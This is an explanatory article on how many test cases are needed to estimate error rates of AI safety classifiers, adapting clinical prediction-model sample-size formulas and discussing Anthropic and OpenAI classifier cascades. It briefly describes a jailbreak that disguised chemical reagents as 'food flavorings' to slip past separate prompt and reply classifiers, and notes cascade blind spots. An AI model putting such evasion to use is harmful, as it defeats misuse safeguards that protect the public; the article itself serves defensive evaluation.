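# Sample sizes for evaluating AI safety classifiers at a fixed threshold: what clinical prediction-model guidance offers

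## Safety classifiers and the measures of their errors

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a user's prompts, an AI model's replies, or whole exchanges, and blocks or reroutes any that score as harmful. Developers of the most capable language models use these classifiers mainly to keep people from getting help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests prevents some of this misuse, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past the safeguards.

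Safety classifiers miss some harmful exchanges and flag some harmless ones. A developer or an outside auditor has to estimate how often each error happens from a test set, and the estimate can be far off if the test set is small. Medical models that predict who has a disease present the same problem, and clinical statisticians have published rules for how many cases are needed to test them. The most recent are in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025).

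### How a safety classifier works

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The developers start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is not. For instance, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example prompts and replies, both allowed and disallowed, and the developers train classifiers on them. One classifier scores the prompt, and a second scores the reply as the model writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once that estimate passes the decision threshold.

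A system can respond to a flagged request without blocking it. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, a less capable model answered flagged requests in Fable's place. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A lower threshold catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while false alarms stayed under set limits. One limit was a 0.5-percentage-point increase in refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, but its training and constitution had changed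 as well as its thresholds.

Developers sometimes accept false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. In a later post, Anthropic says it can adjust this margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for previous models. A classifier's error rates therefore apply only to the threshold at which they were measured.

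Anthropic's second generation of classifiers has two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could beat classifiers that looked at prompts and replies separately. An attacker might have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt. So they switched to an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. It worked better but cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

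The two-stage design reduces that computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger, more accurate classifier. A linear probe first screens every exchange. The probe is a classifier that needs very little extra computation because it reuses numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the larger classifier) determines whether the exchange is refused. The design can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a flag at this stage sends the exchange to the larger classifier rather than refusing it.

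Cunningham and colleagues ran the cascade on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. The cascade used roughly one-fortieth of the computation that the single exchange classifier needed.

A cascade can catch only the harmful exchanges that its first stage escalates. If the probe escalated 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage flagged 97% of those, the system would catch about 95% of the harmful exchanges, and improving the second stage could not raise that figure above 98%. An auditor therefore wants error rates for the whole cascade.

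OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier first picks out messages about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. These go to a "safety reasoner", a model that places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. The first tier therefore selects messages by topic rather than by signs of harm, as Anthropic's probe does.

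### The two-by-two table

Counting errors requires knowing whether each exchange was harmful and whether the classifier flagged it. Whittle and colleagues treat a case as flagged when its score is above the threshold, and as passed when its score is at or below it. A reply scored at every token still counts as one case, which is flagged if any score is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if a flag came at any point in the reply, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

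The running example is a hypothetical classifier that flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.05% of harmless ones, on traffic where 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Both rates are realistic. Sharma and colleagues' guarded model refused about 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the classifiers' training, and the later cascade flagged 0.05% of real traffic. These figures come from different systems, and the 95% describes deliberate attacks, not ordinary harmful requests.

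The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. For scale, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy, though harassment is a very different harm from help with a weapon.

A million conversations of this kind divide as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 true positives (TP) | 500 false positives (FP) | 595 |
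| **Passed** | 5 false negatives (FN) | 999,400 true negatives (TN) | 999,405 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All six of the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.95 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.9995 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.16 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.999995 |
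| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.9995 |
| F1 score | 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) | 0.27 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. One minus sensitivity is the miss rate, here 5%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the classifier lets through, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 0.05%. Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so neither depends directly on how common harmful cases are.

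The predictive values are proportions of the row totals. PPV is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and NPV is the share of passed cases that are harmless. In the example, only 95 of the 595 flagged conversations are harmful, so about five in six flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is very small. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even that small rate produces 500 false positives. Machine-learning papers call PPV "precision", but from here on that word has only its statistical meaning, the narrowness of a confidence interval.

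Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. It is nearly useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.9999, higher than the one in the example. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which stays near the smaller of the two. With a PPV of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 0.95, the F1 score is 0.27, while the ordinary average is about 0.55.

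The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. In the example, the flag rate is 595 in a million, or about 0.06%, and the false positive rate is 0.05%. The two rates are close as long as harmful traffic is rare. Published accounts mix the two rates. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, while Anthropic presents the same number as a refusal rate on harmless queries.

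More importantly for an auditor, calculating a flag rate requires no labels, while calculating any of the six measures does. A developer can count the 595 flagged conversations from its logs. But someone has to examine those conversations to learn that 95 were harmful, and has to find the 5 harmful conversations among the 999,405 that passed.

### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a tester runs the classifier on 100 harmful conversations and it flags 95. The estimate of sensitivity is 0.95. Another 100 conversations from the same source might have given 92 or 98, by luck of the draw alone. The standard error measures this scatter: it is roughly how far an estimate typically lands from the true value when the tester draws a fresh sample of the same size. For a proportion *p* that comes from *n* independent cases, it is

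SE = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 100, the standard error is √(0.0475 / 100), or about 0.022. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 0.907 to 0.993. If many testers each drew a sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

If a classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful conversations, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 9%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many cases. With 380 catches out of 400, the interval would run from 0.929 to 0.971.

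Sharma and colleagues calculated the error bars for their automated tests this way. Their classifiers reduced the success rate of the 5,681 jailbreak attempts to 4.4%, and the formula gives a 95% interval of about 3.9% to 4.9%.

The formula is an approximation that fails when there are very few errors. A classifier that caught 100 out of 100 harmful cases would get a standard error of zero, even though 100 cases can't prove it perfect. In the formula, *n* is the number of cases in the measure's denominator: harmful cases for sensitivity, harmless cases for specificity, and flagged cases for PPV. The F1 score is not a simple proportion and has a longer formula.

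### Why an auditor needs to know the size of the test set

OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 card that its monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% on a biology test set and 80.6% on a cybersecurity test set. It gave neither the number of test cases nor a confidence interval alongside these figures. A recall of 94.8% could mean that the system caught 237 of 250 dangerous requests, or 2,370 of 2,500. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 2.4% to 8.0% in the smaller test and from 4.3% to 6.1% in the larger one. An auditor who had to confirm that the system misses no more than 7% of dangerous biology requests could do so with the larger test but not with the smaller. The same applies to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is really better than the last.

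More cases would settle such questions, but harmful ones are expensive to obtain. OpenAI had specialists in biology and cybersecurity validate its test examples, which mixed borderline cases from real traffic with synthetic ones. Sampling ordinary traffic does not avoid the expense, because few conversations are harmful. In the running example, an auditor who labelled a million random conversations could estimate the false positive rate very precisely, but would find only about 100 harmful conversations, leaving an interval for sensitivity of 0.907 to 0.993.

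## The clinical rules and the choice of a target precision

Harmful cases are expensive, so an auditor needs to know the minimum number required. The clinical rules give minimums for external validation, which means testing a finished model on new patients from the population where doctors will use it. The first rules were round numbers, which statisticians have since replaced with calculations specific to each model and population.

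### From round numbers to tailored calculations

The usual round number was 100 "events", meaning patients who turn out to have the outcome that the model predicts. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, trace its history. Harrell and colleagues suggested at least 100 events, and Vergouwe and colleagues asked for 100 non-events as well. Vergouwe's figure came from a power calculation: a test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a given change in performance, such as a difference of 0.1 in the c-statistic. (The c-statistic is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it.)

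Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew samples from the records of more than 2 million British patients and compared the estimates from each sample with the values in the full data. They used twelve sample sizes, from 5 events to 1,000, with 10,000 samples at each size, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200. Just under half of published validations had used fewer than 100 events. One had used a single event and reported a c-statistic of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

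Even 200 events can be too few. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated validations of a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. With about 100 events, the c-statistic was estimated precisely, with an average interval 0.09 wide. The calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme, was estimated less precisely. Its interval was 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. Narrowing it to 0.2 required 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had a clot. The required number also depended on how common the outcome was and how widely the predicted risks were spread, so no single number could suit every model.

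*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas that mostly replace simulation, which is slow. For the thrombosis model, the formulas give 2,407 patients, close to Snell's figure. For a model of heart valve failure, which affected 1.8% of patients, they give 9,835 patients, of whom only about 177 would have a failed valve.

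The accuracy of these calculations depends on the guesses used as inputs. For the valve model, two cruder guesses about the spread of predicted risks gave sample sizes of 4,555 and 17,049 patients. Riley's team recommends a pilot study when the spread is unknown, and the pilot patients can count towards the final sample.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, BMJ, 2024) brought the approach to a general medical audience. None of this work covered sensitivity, predictive values or the F1 score as targets. Whittle and colleagues added them in July 2025 because studies of machine-learning models often report them.

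### Solving for the number of cases

The calculation runs the formula for the standard error of a proportion *p* backwards. A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide in all, so someone planning a test divides the widest acceptable interval, *W*, by 3.92 to get the target standard error, and solves for the number of cases:

*n* = *p* (1 − *p*) / SE² = 15.4 × *p* (1 − *p*) / *W*²

(One line of Whittle's paper multiplies 1.96 by SE² instead of SE. It is a misprint, and the paper's results use SE.)

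Only cases in the measure's denominator count towards *n*, so for a random sample of the whole population the total is

*N* = *n* / (share of the sample that falls in the denominator)

The share of cases used to calculate each measure is the prevalence φ for sensitivity, 1 − φ for specificity, the flag rate for PPV, one minus the flag rate for NPV, and 1 for accuracy. For the F1 score, the sample size is found by trying successive values of *N* until the confidence interval is narrow enough.

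The tester has to supply three inputs before seeing any data:

- **The performance expected.** Whittle and colleagues suggest taking it from the study that developed the model.
- **The prevalence expected**, from earlier studies of the same population.
- **The target width.** They suggest 0.1 or less, and say openly that the choice is subjective.

The third input has a large effect: going from 0.1 to 0.08 raises the requirement by more than half.

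A sample of the calculated size gives the target width only on average, so chance can make the actual interval wider even if every input is right. Snell and colleagues mention the stricter option of choosing a size at which 95% of simulated studies reach the target, but this requires more patients. A Bayesian could plan similarly, using the width of a credible interval.

### The COVID-19 example

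Whittle and colleagues work through the sample size calculation for the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model, which predicts whether an adult in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, meaning that the patient will need ventilatory support or critical care, or will die. The model had passed an earlier validation on 8,239 patients in London, about 43% of whom deteriorated, but it needed another because vaccines had since been introduced.

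To get the expected performance, they simulated a million patients whose predicted risks had roughly the published distribution, and applied a threshold of 0.1. The table gives the number of patients needed for an interval 0.1 wide. The third and fourth columns are approximations from the formulas above.

| Measure | Expected value | Cases needed in the denominator | Share of all patients | Total patients |
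|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.510 | 385 | 100% | 385 |
| Specificity | 0.147 | 193 without the outcome | 57% | 338 |
| Sensitivity | 0.988 | 18 with the outcome | 43% | 42 |
| PPV | 0.468 | 383 flagged | 91% | 423 |
| NPV | 0.943 | 83 passed | 9% | 933 |
| F1 score | 0.636 | (not a simple proportion) | | 400 |

A study that estimates all six measures needs the largest of their sample sizes, which is the 933 patients required for NPV. That number is high because the threshold is low. The model flags about 91% of patients, so a study has to recruit 933 to get 83 unflagged ones.

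The figure of 42 patients for sensitivity is unreliable. Only about 18 of them would deteriorate, and a model with a sensitivity of 0.988 would catch all 18 about 80% of the time, giving a standard error of zero. Because the formula is unreliable near 0 and 1, Whittle and colleagues repeated the calculation with the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data. They report that the answer stayed at 42. But with 18 cases, the Agresti–Coull formula printed in their paper gives an interval about 0.28 wide. Narrowing it to 0.1 takes a little over 60 patients who deteriorate, or roughly 144 patients in all.

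In the clinical setting this error is harmless, because estimating other measures requires far more patients anyway. An auditor who used the formula for sensitivity alone would not have that larger sample, and safety classifiers are supposed to have sensitivities near 1.

The required sample size depends on the threshold as much as on the width of the confidence interval. At a threshold of 0.3, the expected sensitivity falls to 0.867, and the number of patients needed to estimate it rises from 42 to 413. The number needed for NPV falls from 933 to 614. Whittle and colleagues therefore advise repeating the calculation over a range of reasonable thresholds. The same advice suits a developer that might change its safety margin after the audit.

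Ensor's *pmvalsampsize* (2023), a free package for R with versions for Stata and Python, can do the arithmetic. Whittle and colleagues say that they have added the threshold measures to all three, but R users should check their version, because the manual for version 0.1.0 (R Documentation, *pmvalsampsize*) lists sensitivity and specificity only as inputs to another calculation and has no option for setting their target widths. In the Stata command printed in the BMJ article, `oeciwidth(.12)` should be `oeciwidth(.22)` to match the width given in the text. The printed value would raise one of the requirements from 423 patients to about 1,400.

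### Calibration slope and net benefit

Whittle and colleagues want a study to be large enough for calibration, discrimination (the c-statistic) and net benefit first, and then for their own measures. In the BMJ guidance, the COVID-19 model needed 347 patients for the c-statistic, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected events, and 949, 408 of whom would deteriorate, for the calibration slope. The slope therefore set the size of the study, though NPV needed almost as many patients (933).

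Calibration means agreement between predicted and actual risks. If a model gives a thousand patients a 10% risk, about a hundred of them should have the outcome. To measure the slope, the tester converts each predicted probability to log-odds, log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ), and fits a logistic regression to the real outcomes:

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × (predicted log-odds)

The coefficient β is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, usually because the developers overfitted the model to their own data. With β = 0.8 and α = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 15%, and those with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of about 85%.

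A slope is harder to estimate than a proportion because it depends on how outcomes change across the whole range of predictions. If most patients have similar predicted risks, the data say little about it. The 2021 formula captures this with three averages over the expected patients. Write *v* for *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now a patient's risk, and *L* for the predicted log-odds. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the averages of *v*, *vL* and *vL*², then

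*N* = *A* / ( SE² × (*AC* − *B*²) )

In the thrombosis example, *A* is 0.1289, *B* is −0.1237 and *C* is 0.2784. A target width of 0.2 means a standard error of 0.051, which gives the 2,407 patients mentioned earlier.

The target width for the slope is a judgement too. The BMJ guidance used 0.3 for the COVID-19 model, which required 949 patients. A width of 0.2 would have required 2,137. Riley and colleagues plotted simulated calibration curves at both sizes, found the larger studies only slightly more consistent, and decided that the extra patients would be hard to justify. With 233 patients, which contain 100 events, the observed risk at a given prediction varied by 0.2 to 0.25 from one simulated study to the next.

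Net benefit measures whether acting on the model's flags does more good than harm. At a threshold *t* it is

net benefit = TP / *N* − (FP / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last factor sets the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. A doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 10% is willing to treat nine patients needlessly in order to treat one who needs it, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. The threshold therefore needs a justification, because choosing it commits the user to a view of how bad a false positive is compared with a missed case.

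At a threshold of 0.1, the COVID-19 model has a net benefit of 0.371, compared with 0.367 for flagging every patient. Despite its sensitivity of 0.988, the model is therefore worth only about 4 extra true positives per 1,000 patients over treating everyone. The published calculation requires only 38 patients to estimate net benefit at this threshold, which is too few to detect a gain that small. Riley and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that a study might aim for an interval that excludes the "treat all" value. Unlike a standard interval width, that target is based on a decision someone has to make.

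Whittle and colleagues do not endorse threshold measures unless there is strong evidence for using them, such as input from clinicians and patients, economic analysis or a biological rationale. Researchers often pick thresholds ad hoc, or by maximizing some statistic on their own data, and another sample from the same population would then have given a different threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call accuracy, sensitivity, PPV, F1 and the other classification measures "improper" at most thresholds of clinical interest, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones. When they corrected the probabilities from an ovarian cancer model, the measures designed to reward good probabilities improved, while most of the summary classification scores got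 markedly worse.

### What carries over to a safety classifier

The basic calculation applies unchanged because it needs only a yes-or-no outcome, a yes-or-no flag and independent cases. The argument for prioritizing the calibration slope mostly doesn't carry over, because a classifier that blocks everything scoring above a threshold uses only the order of the scores. If a developer squared the threshold and every score between 0 and 1, calibration would change, but the classifier would block the same exchanges and have the same error rates. Anthropic's cascade also applies a threshold at its last step, where it refuses based on a weighted sum of two scores.

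Whittle and colleagues make a similar exception for a large language model that outputs only a classification. They write that their formulas could stand alone there, because nobody can assess the model's calibration. A safety classifier that produces a score falls slightly outside the exception as they word it, but the reason for it still applies if nobody reads the score as a probability. Calibration would matter again if a developer added up scores to estimate the amount of harmful traffic, or calculated the threshold from the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

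The objection to unjustified thresholds is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's developers chose the thresholds for their first classifiers to keep false alarms under a set limit, which amounts to a minimum specificity. Van Calster and colleagues say that decision analysis gives no basis for fixing a minimum sensitivity or specificity, because the trade-off it implies between missed cases and false alarms depends on prevalence.

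In the running example, the classifier produces 500 false positives and 95 true positives, or about 5 false positives per true positive. If harmful conversations were one-tenth as common, the same classifier would still meet the same budget, but it would produce about 53 false positives per true positive.

Still, a budget is less arbitrary than maximizing a statistic, because it can stand for a real limit, such as how many interruptions users will tolerate or how many flags the staff can review. Van Calster and colleagues accept that resource constraints may play a role in setting thresholds. There is also no agreement on how many false alarms are worth accepting to stop one request for help with a biological weapon. An auditor can reasonably take the threshold as given and report the number of false alarms per catch next to the error rates, so that others can judge the trade-off. In the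 running example, having the classifier is better than having none if one catch is worth more than about 5 false alarms. Whether the threshold is in the right place depends instead on the extra catches and extra false alarms that a small change would bring.

If the developer has no cost ratio and the scores are not probabilities, the developer cannot use net benefit in its usual form. Van Calster and colleagues describe an alternative called expected cost. The user states the cost of each error, calculates the total cost at every possible threshold, and chooses the threshold with the lowest total. The method still requires the costs, but it uses only the order of the scores.

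A budget also simplifies planning, because the developer has tuned the threshold to a known false positive rate, and one minus that rate is a sensible guess at the expected specificity. The auditor still has to measure specificity on fresh conversations, because a threshold tuned on one sample will not meet the budget exactly on another.

### Absolute and relative precision

The suggested width of 0.1 carries over least well. For the running example's false positive rate of 0.0005, the formula with *W* = 0.1 gives a required sample of 0.77 harmless conversations, which is absurd. An interval 0.1 wide is precise enough for a proportion near the middle of the scale, like most of those in the COVID-19 example, but it is far too wide to be useful for a rate of 1 in 2,000.

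A width of 0.1 is a problem because it is absolute, a fixed distance on the scale from 0 to 1. The alternative is to set the width as a proportion of the rate. *Sample size determination in health studies*, a World Health Organization manual (Lwanga and Lemeshow, 1991), illustrates the difference with a survey of childhood vaccination where coverage is about 50%. Estimating coverage to within 10 percentage points (40% to 60%) takes 96 children, while estimating it to within 10% of its value (45% to 55%) takes 384.

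The relative formula follows from the standard error in two steps. Let *r* be the relative half-width, so that the interval runs from *p* − *rp* to *p* + *rp*, and let *z* be 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting the half-width equal to *z* standard errors gives *rp* = *z* √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *N* ). Squaring both sides and solving for *N* gives

*N* = *z*² (1 − *p*) / ( *p* *r*² )

*N* again counts only the cases in the denominator. With *p* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.05, the formula gives 4,610, which matches the figure in Lwanga and Lemeshow's table for a survey of prenatal care.

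For a small *p*, the expected number of errors in the test, *Np*, is close to 3.84 / *r*², whatever the value of *p*. About 15 observed errors are enough to estimate the error rate to within 50% of its value, about 96 to within 20%, and about 384 to within 10%. The figure of 96 is close to the clinical rule of 100 events, but that rule counts patients with the outcome, most of whom a good model classifies correctly, while the tester here has to count the classifier's errors.

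Clinical statisticians already use relative precision for one measure, the ratio of observed to expected events. Their sample size formula for this ratio has the same form as the one above, and it requires many more patients when events are rare. An interval about 10% either side of a perfect ratio requires 385 patients if half have the outcome and 3,461 if a tenth do. Riley and colleagues relax the target when events are rare. For the heart valve model, they accepted a wide interval, from 0.62 to 1.62, because with a 1.8% outcome even the upper end meant an absolute error of about one percentage point.

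That reasoning is sound for a doctor advising one patient, but less reassuring for a system that screens very large numbers of conversations. In a billion harmless conversations, the difference between a false positive rate of 0.05% and one of 0.08% is 300,000 wrongful interruptions. The target precision should depend on how much harm a given error would do at the scale of use, and for rare errors that usually means choosing a relative width.

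The required sample size also depends on which rate the width is relative to. If an auditor expects a sensitivity of 0.95 and wants to estimate it to within 10% of its value, the formula gives 21 harmful cases. Estimating the miss rate of 0.05 to within 10% of its value requires 7,300. In a report, "10% relative precision" could mean either. For a safety audit the miss rate is the natural choice, since a rise from 5% to 10% doubles the harm that gets through, while sensitivity falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. A looser target of 50% of the miss rate, for an interval from 2.5% to 7.5%, reduces the number to 292.

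The cautious assumption about performance also depends on whether the target width is absolute or relative. For an absolute width, Lwanga and Lemeshow advise a planner with no idea of the rate to assume 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a relative width, they advise assuming the smallest plausible rate, because the required sample grows as the rate falls. A better classifier therefore needs a larger test set to meet the same relative width. If the expected miss rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, the required number of harmful cases would rise from 292 to about 600.

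## Specificity: how many harmless conversations to test

For a random sample of all cases, Whittle and colleagues give the number needed to estimate specificity as

*N* = specificity × (1 − specificity) / ( SE² × (1 − φ) )

The formula includes the factor 1 − φ because only harmless conversations count towards specificity. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, this factor increases the required sample size by about 0.01%, which an auditor can ignore.

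The target width is a bigger problem. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the suggested width of 0.1 requires less than one conversation, as the previous section showed. Even a width of 0.01 requires only 77, and a sample that size would contain no false positives about 96% of the time.

A relative target gives usable numbers. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its value, or between 0.04% and 0.06%, takes

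*N* = 3.84 × 0.9995 / (0.0005 × 0.2²) ≈ 192,000 harmless conversations

which would produce about 96 false positives. A looser target of 50% takes about 31,000 conversations, and a stricter one of 10% takes about 768,000.

The auditor only has to label the flagged conversations. In the running example, the classifier would flag about 114 of 192,000 random conversations, and the auditor would find that about 96 of those were false positives. The false positive rate is that count divided by the number of harmless conversations, which is 192,000 minus the roughly 19 harmful ones. Even a bad guess at that 19 would barely change the rate.

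### Intervals for very small rates

These sample sizes are based on the Wald interval, the simple interval used so far. It works badly for proportions near 0 and 1 because its standard error is calculated from the estimate itself. A tester who happens to find too few false positives gets an estimate of the false-positive rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

Suppose the true false positive rate is 0.05% and a tester runs 6,000 harmless conversations. The expected number of false positives is 3, but about 20% of such tests will find none or one, and the whole 95% Wald interval will then lie below 0.05%. In rare cases, the whole interval will lie above 0.05%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

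The interval can also include impossible values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% (± 0.15%) of harmful child-safety requests, which puts the upper limit at 100.05%. The same card gives no interval for some results of exactly 0% or 100%.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the false positive rate at which a tester would see the observed number of false positives or fewer 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a tester would see that number or more 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be a little wider than necessary.

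The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the estimate. It includes every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate *p̂*. Solving for *p* gives

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

with *z* = 1.96. Its coverage is close to 95% on average, though it can fall somewhat short at particular rates.

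| False positives found | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 6,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.064% | 0% to 0.061% |
| 3 in 6,000 | −0.007% to 0.107% | 0.017% to 0.147% | 0.010% to 0.146% |
| 100 in 200,000 | 0.040% to 0.060% | 0.041% to 0.061% | 0.041% to 0.061% |

With 100 false positives, the three intervals are nearly the same, so the Wald formula is good enough for planning the 192,000-conversation test, but not for reporting a test that found only three false positives.

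When a test finds no false positives, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true false-positive rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. No false positives in about 6,000 conversations therefore puts the rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. The table's upper limits are slightly higher because they come from two-sided intervals, which leave only 2.5% on each side.

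This establishes a bound with relatively few conversations, but only for a classifier whose true false-positive rate is well below the bound. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would have only a 5% chance of producing no false positives in 6,000 conversations. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.004%. If the test finds one false positive, establishing the same bound takes about 9,500 conversations.

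Whittle and colleagues found that switching from the Wald to the Agresti–Coull interval made a negligible difference to their sample sizes. This holds for accuracy (0.510) and PPV (0.468), but the formula printed in their paper gives larger differences as the proportions move towards 0 or 1. With that formula, the switch raises the required sample size by about 4% for specificity (0.147) and by about a quarter for NPV (0.943), from 933 patients to roughly 1,180. It more than triples the requirement for sensitivity (0.988), as the previous section explained.

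The Wald and Agresti–Coull methods differ more when the sample is expected to contain fewer cases of the rarer result. With the Wald sample sizes, the expected number is about 189 for accuracy, 28 for specificity, 5 for NPV and 0.2 for sensitivity. The Agresti–Coull method adds two imaginary cases of each result, which hardly matters when about 189 real ones are expected. In a test of 6,000 conversations with a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would add two imaginary false positives to an expected three.

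### A rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations

Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 more refusals. Nearly all of those 19 conversations were probably harmless, since at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 the whole sample would contain an average of 0.5 harmful conversations.

The figure is a difference between two refusal rates, with and without the classifiers, on the same conversations. A paired difference like this needs its own standard error. Let *b* be the number of conversations that only the guarded system refused, and *c* the number that only the unguarded model refused. Conversations that both refused, or both answered, drop out:

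difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

If the classifiers ran on replies the model had already written, they could only add refusals, so *b* = 19 and *c* = 0. The standard error is then 0.087 points, the Wald interval is 0.21 to 0.55 points, and the Wilson interval is 0.24 to 0.59 points. Both intervals include 0.5, so a sample of this size could not confirm that the rise on Claude.ai stayed under the 0.5-point limit the developers had set for WildChat.

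If the model wrote a fresh reply for each system, it would by chance refuse some conversations only in the unguarded run. With *b* = 29 and *c* = 10, the rise would still be 0.38 points, but the Wald interval would widen to 0.14 to 0.62. An auditor needs both counts because their difference alone doesn't determine the interval.

Suppose the unguarded model refused 3% of conversations. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two refusal rates as coming from separate samples of 5,000, the interval would run from −0.31 to 1.07 points, and the tester would conclude that the classifiers might have had no effect. Pairing removes the noise from conversations the model would have refused anyway. Even with pairing and *c* = 0, estimating a rise of 0.38 points to within 20% of its value takes about 25,000 conversations.

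### Flag rates from a month of traffic

The later cascade's 0.05% came from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many queries it covered. If it covered a million, 500 flags would give an interval of about 0.046% to 0.054%. A month of production traffic probably contains many more queries than that, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main source of uncertainty.

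The larger uncertainty is how many of the flags were wrong. The flag rate combines correct and incorrect flags:

flag rate = φ × sensitivity + (1 − φ) × false positive rate

Every false positive is a flag, so false positives can't exceed 0.05% of traffic, but they could be much rarer. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, the false positive rate would range from about 0.04%, if the classifier caught every harmful query, to 0.05%, if it caught none. If 1 in 2,000 were harmful, all the flags could be correct, which would make the false positive rate zero.

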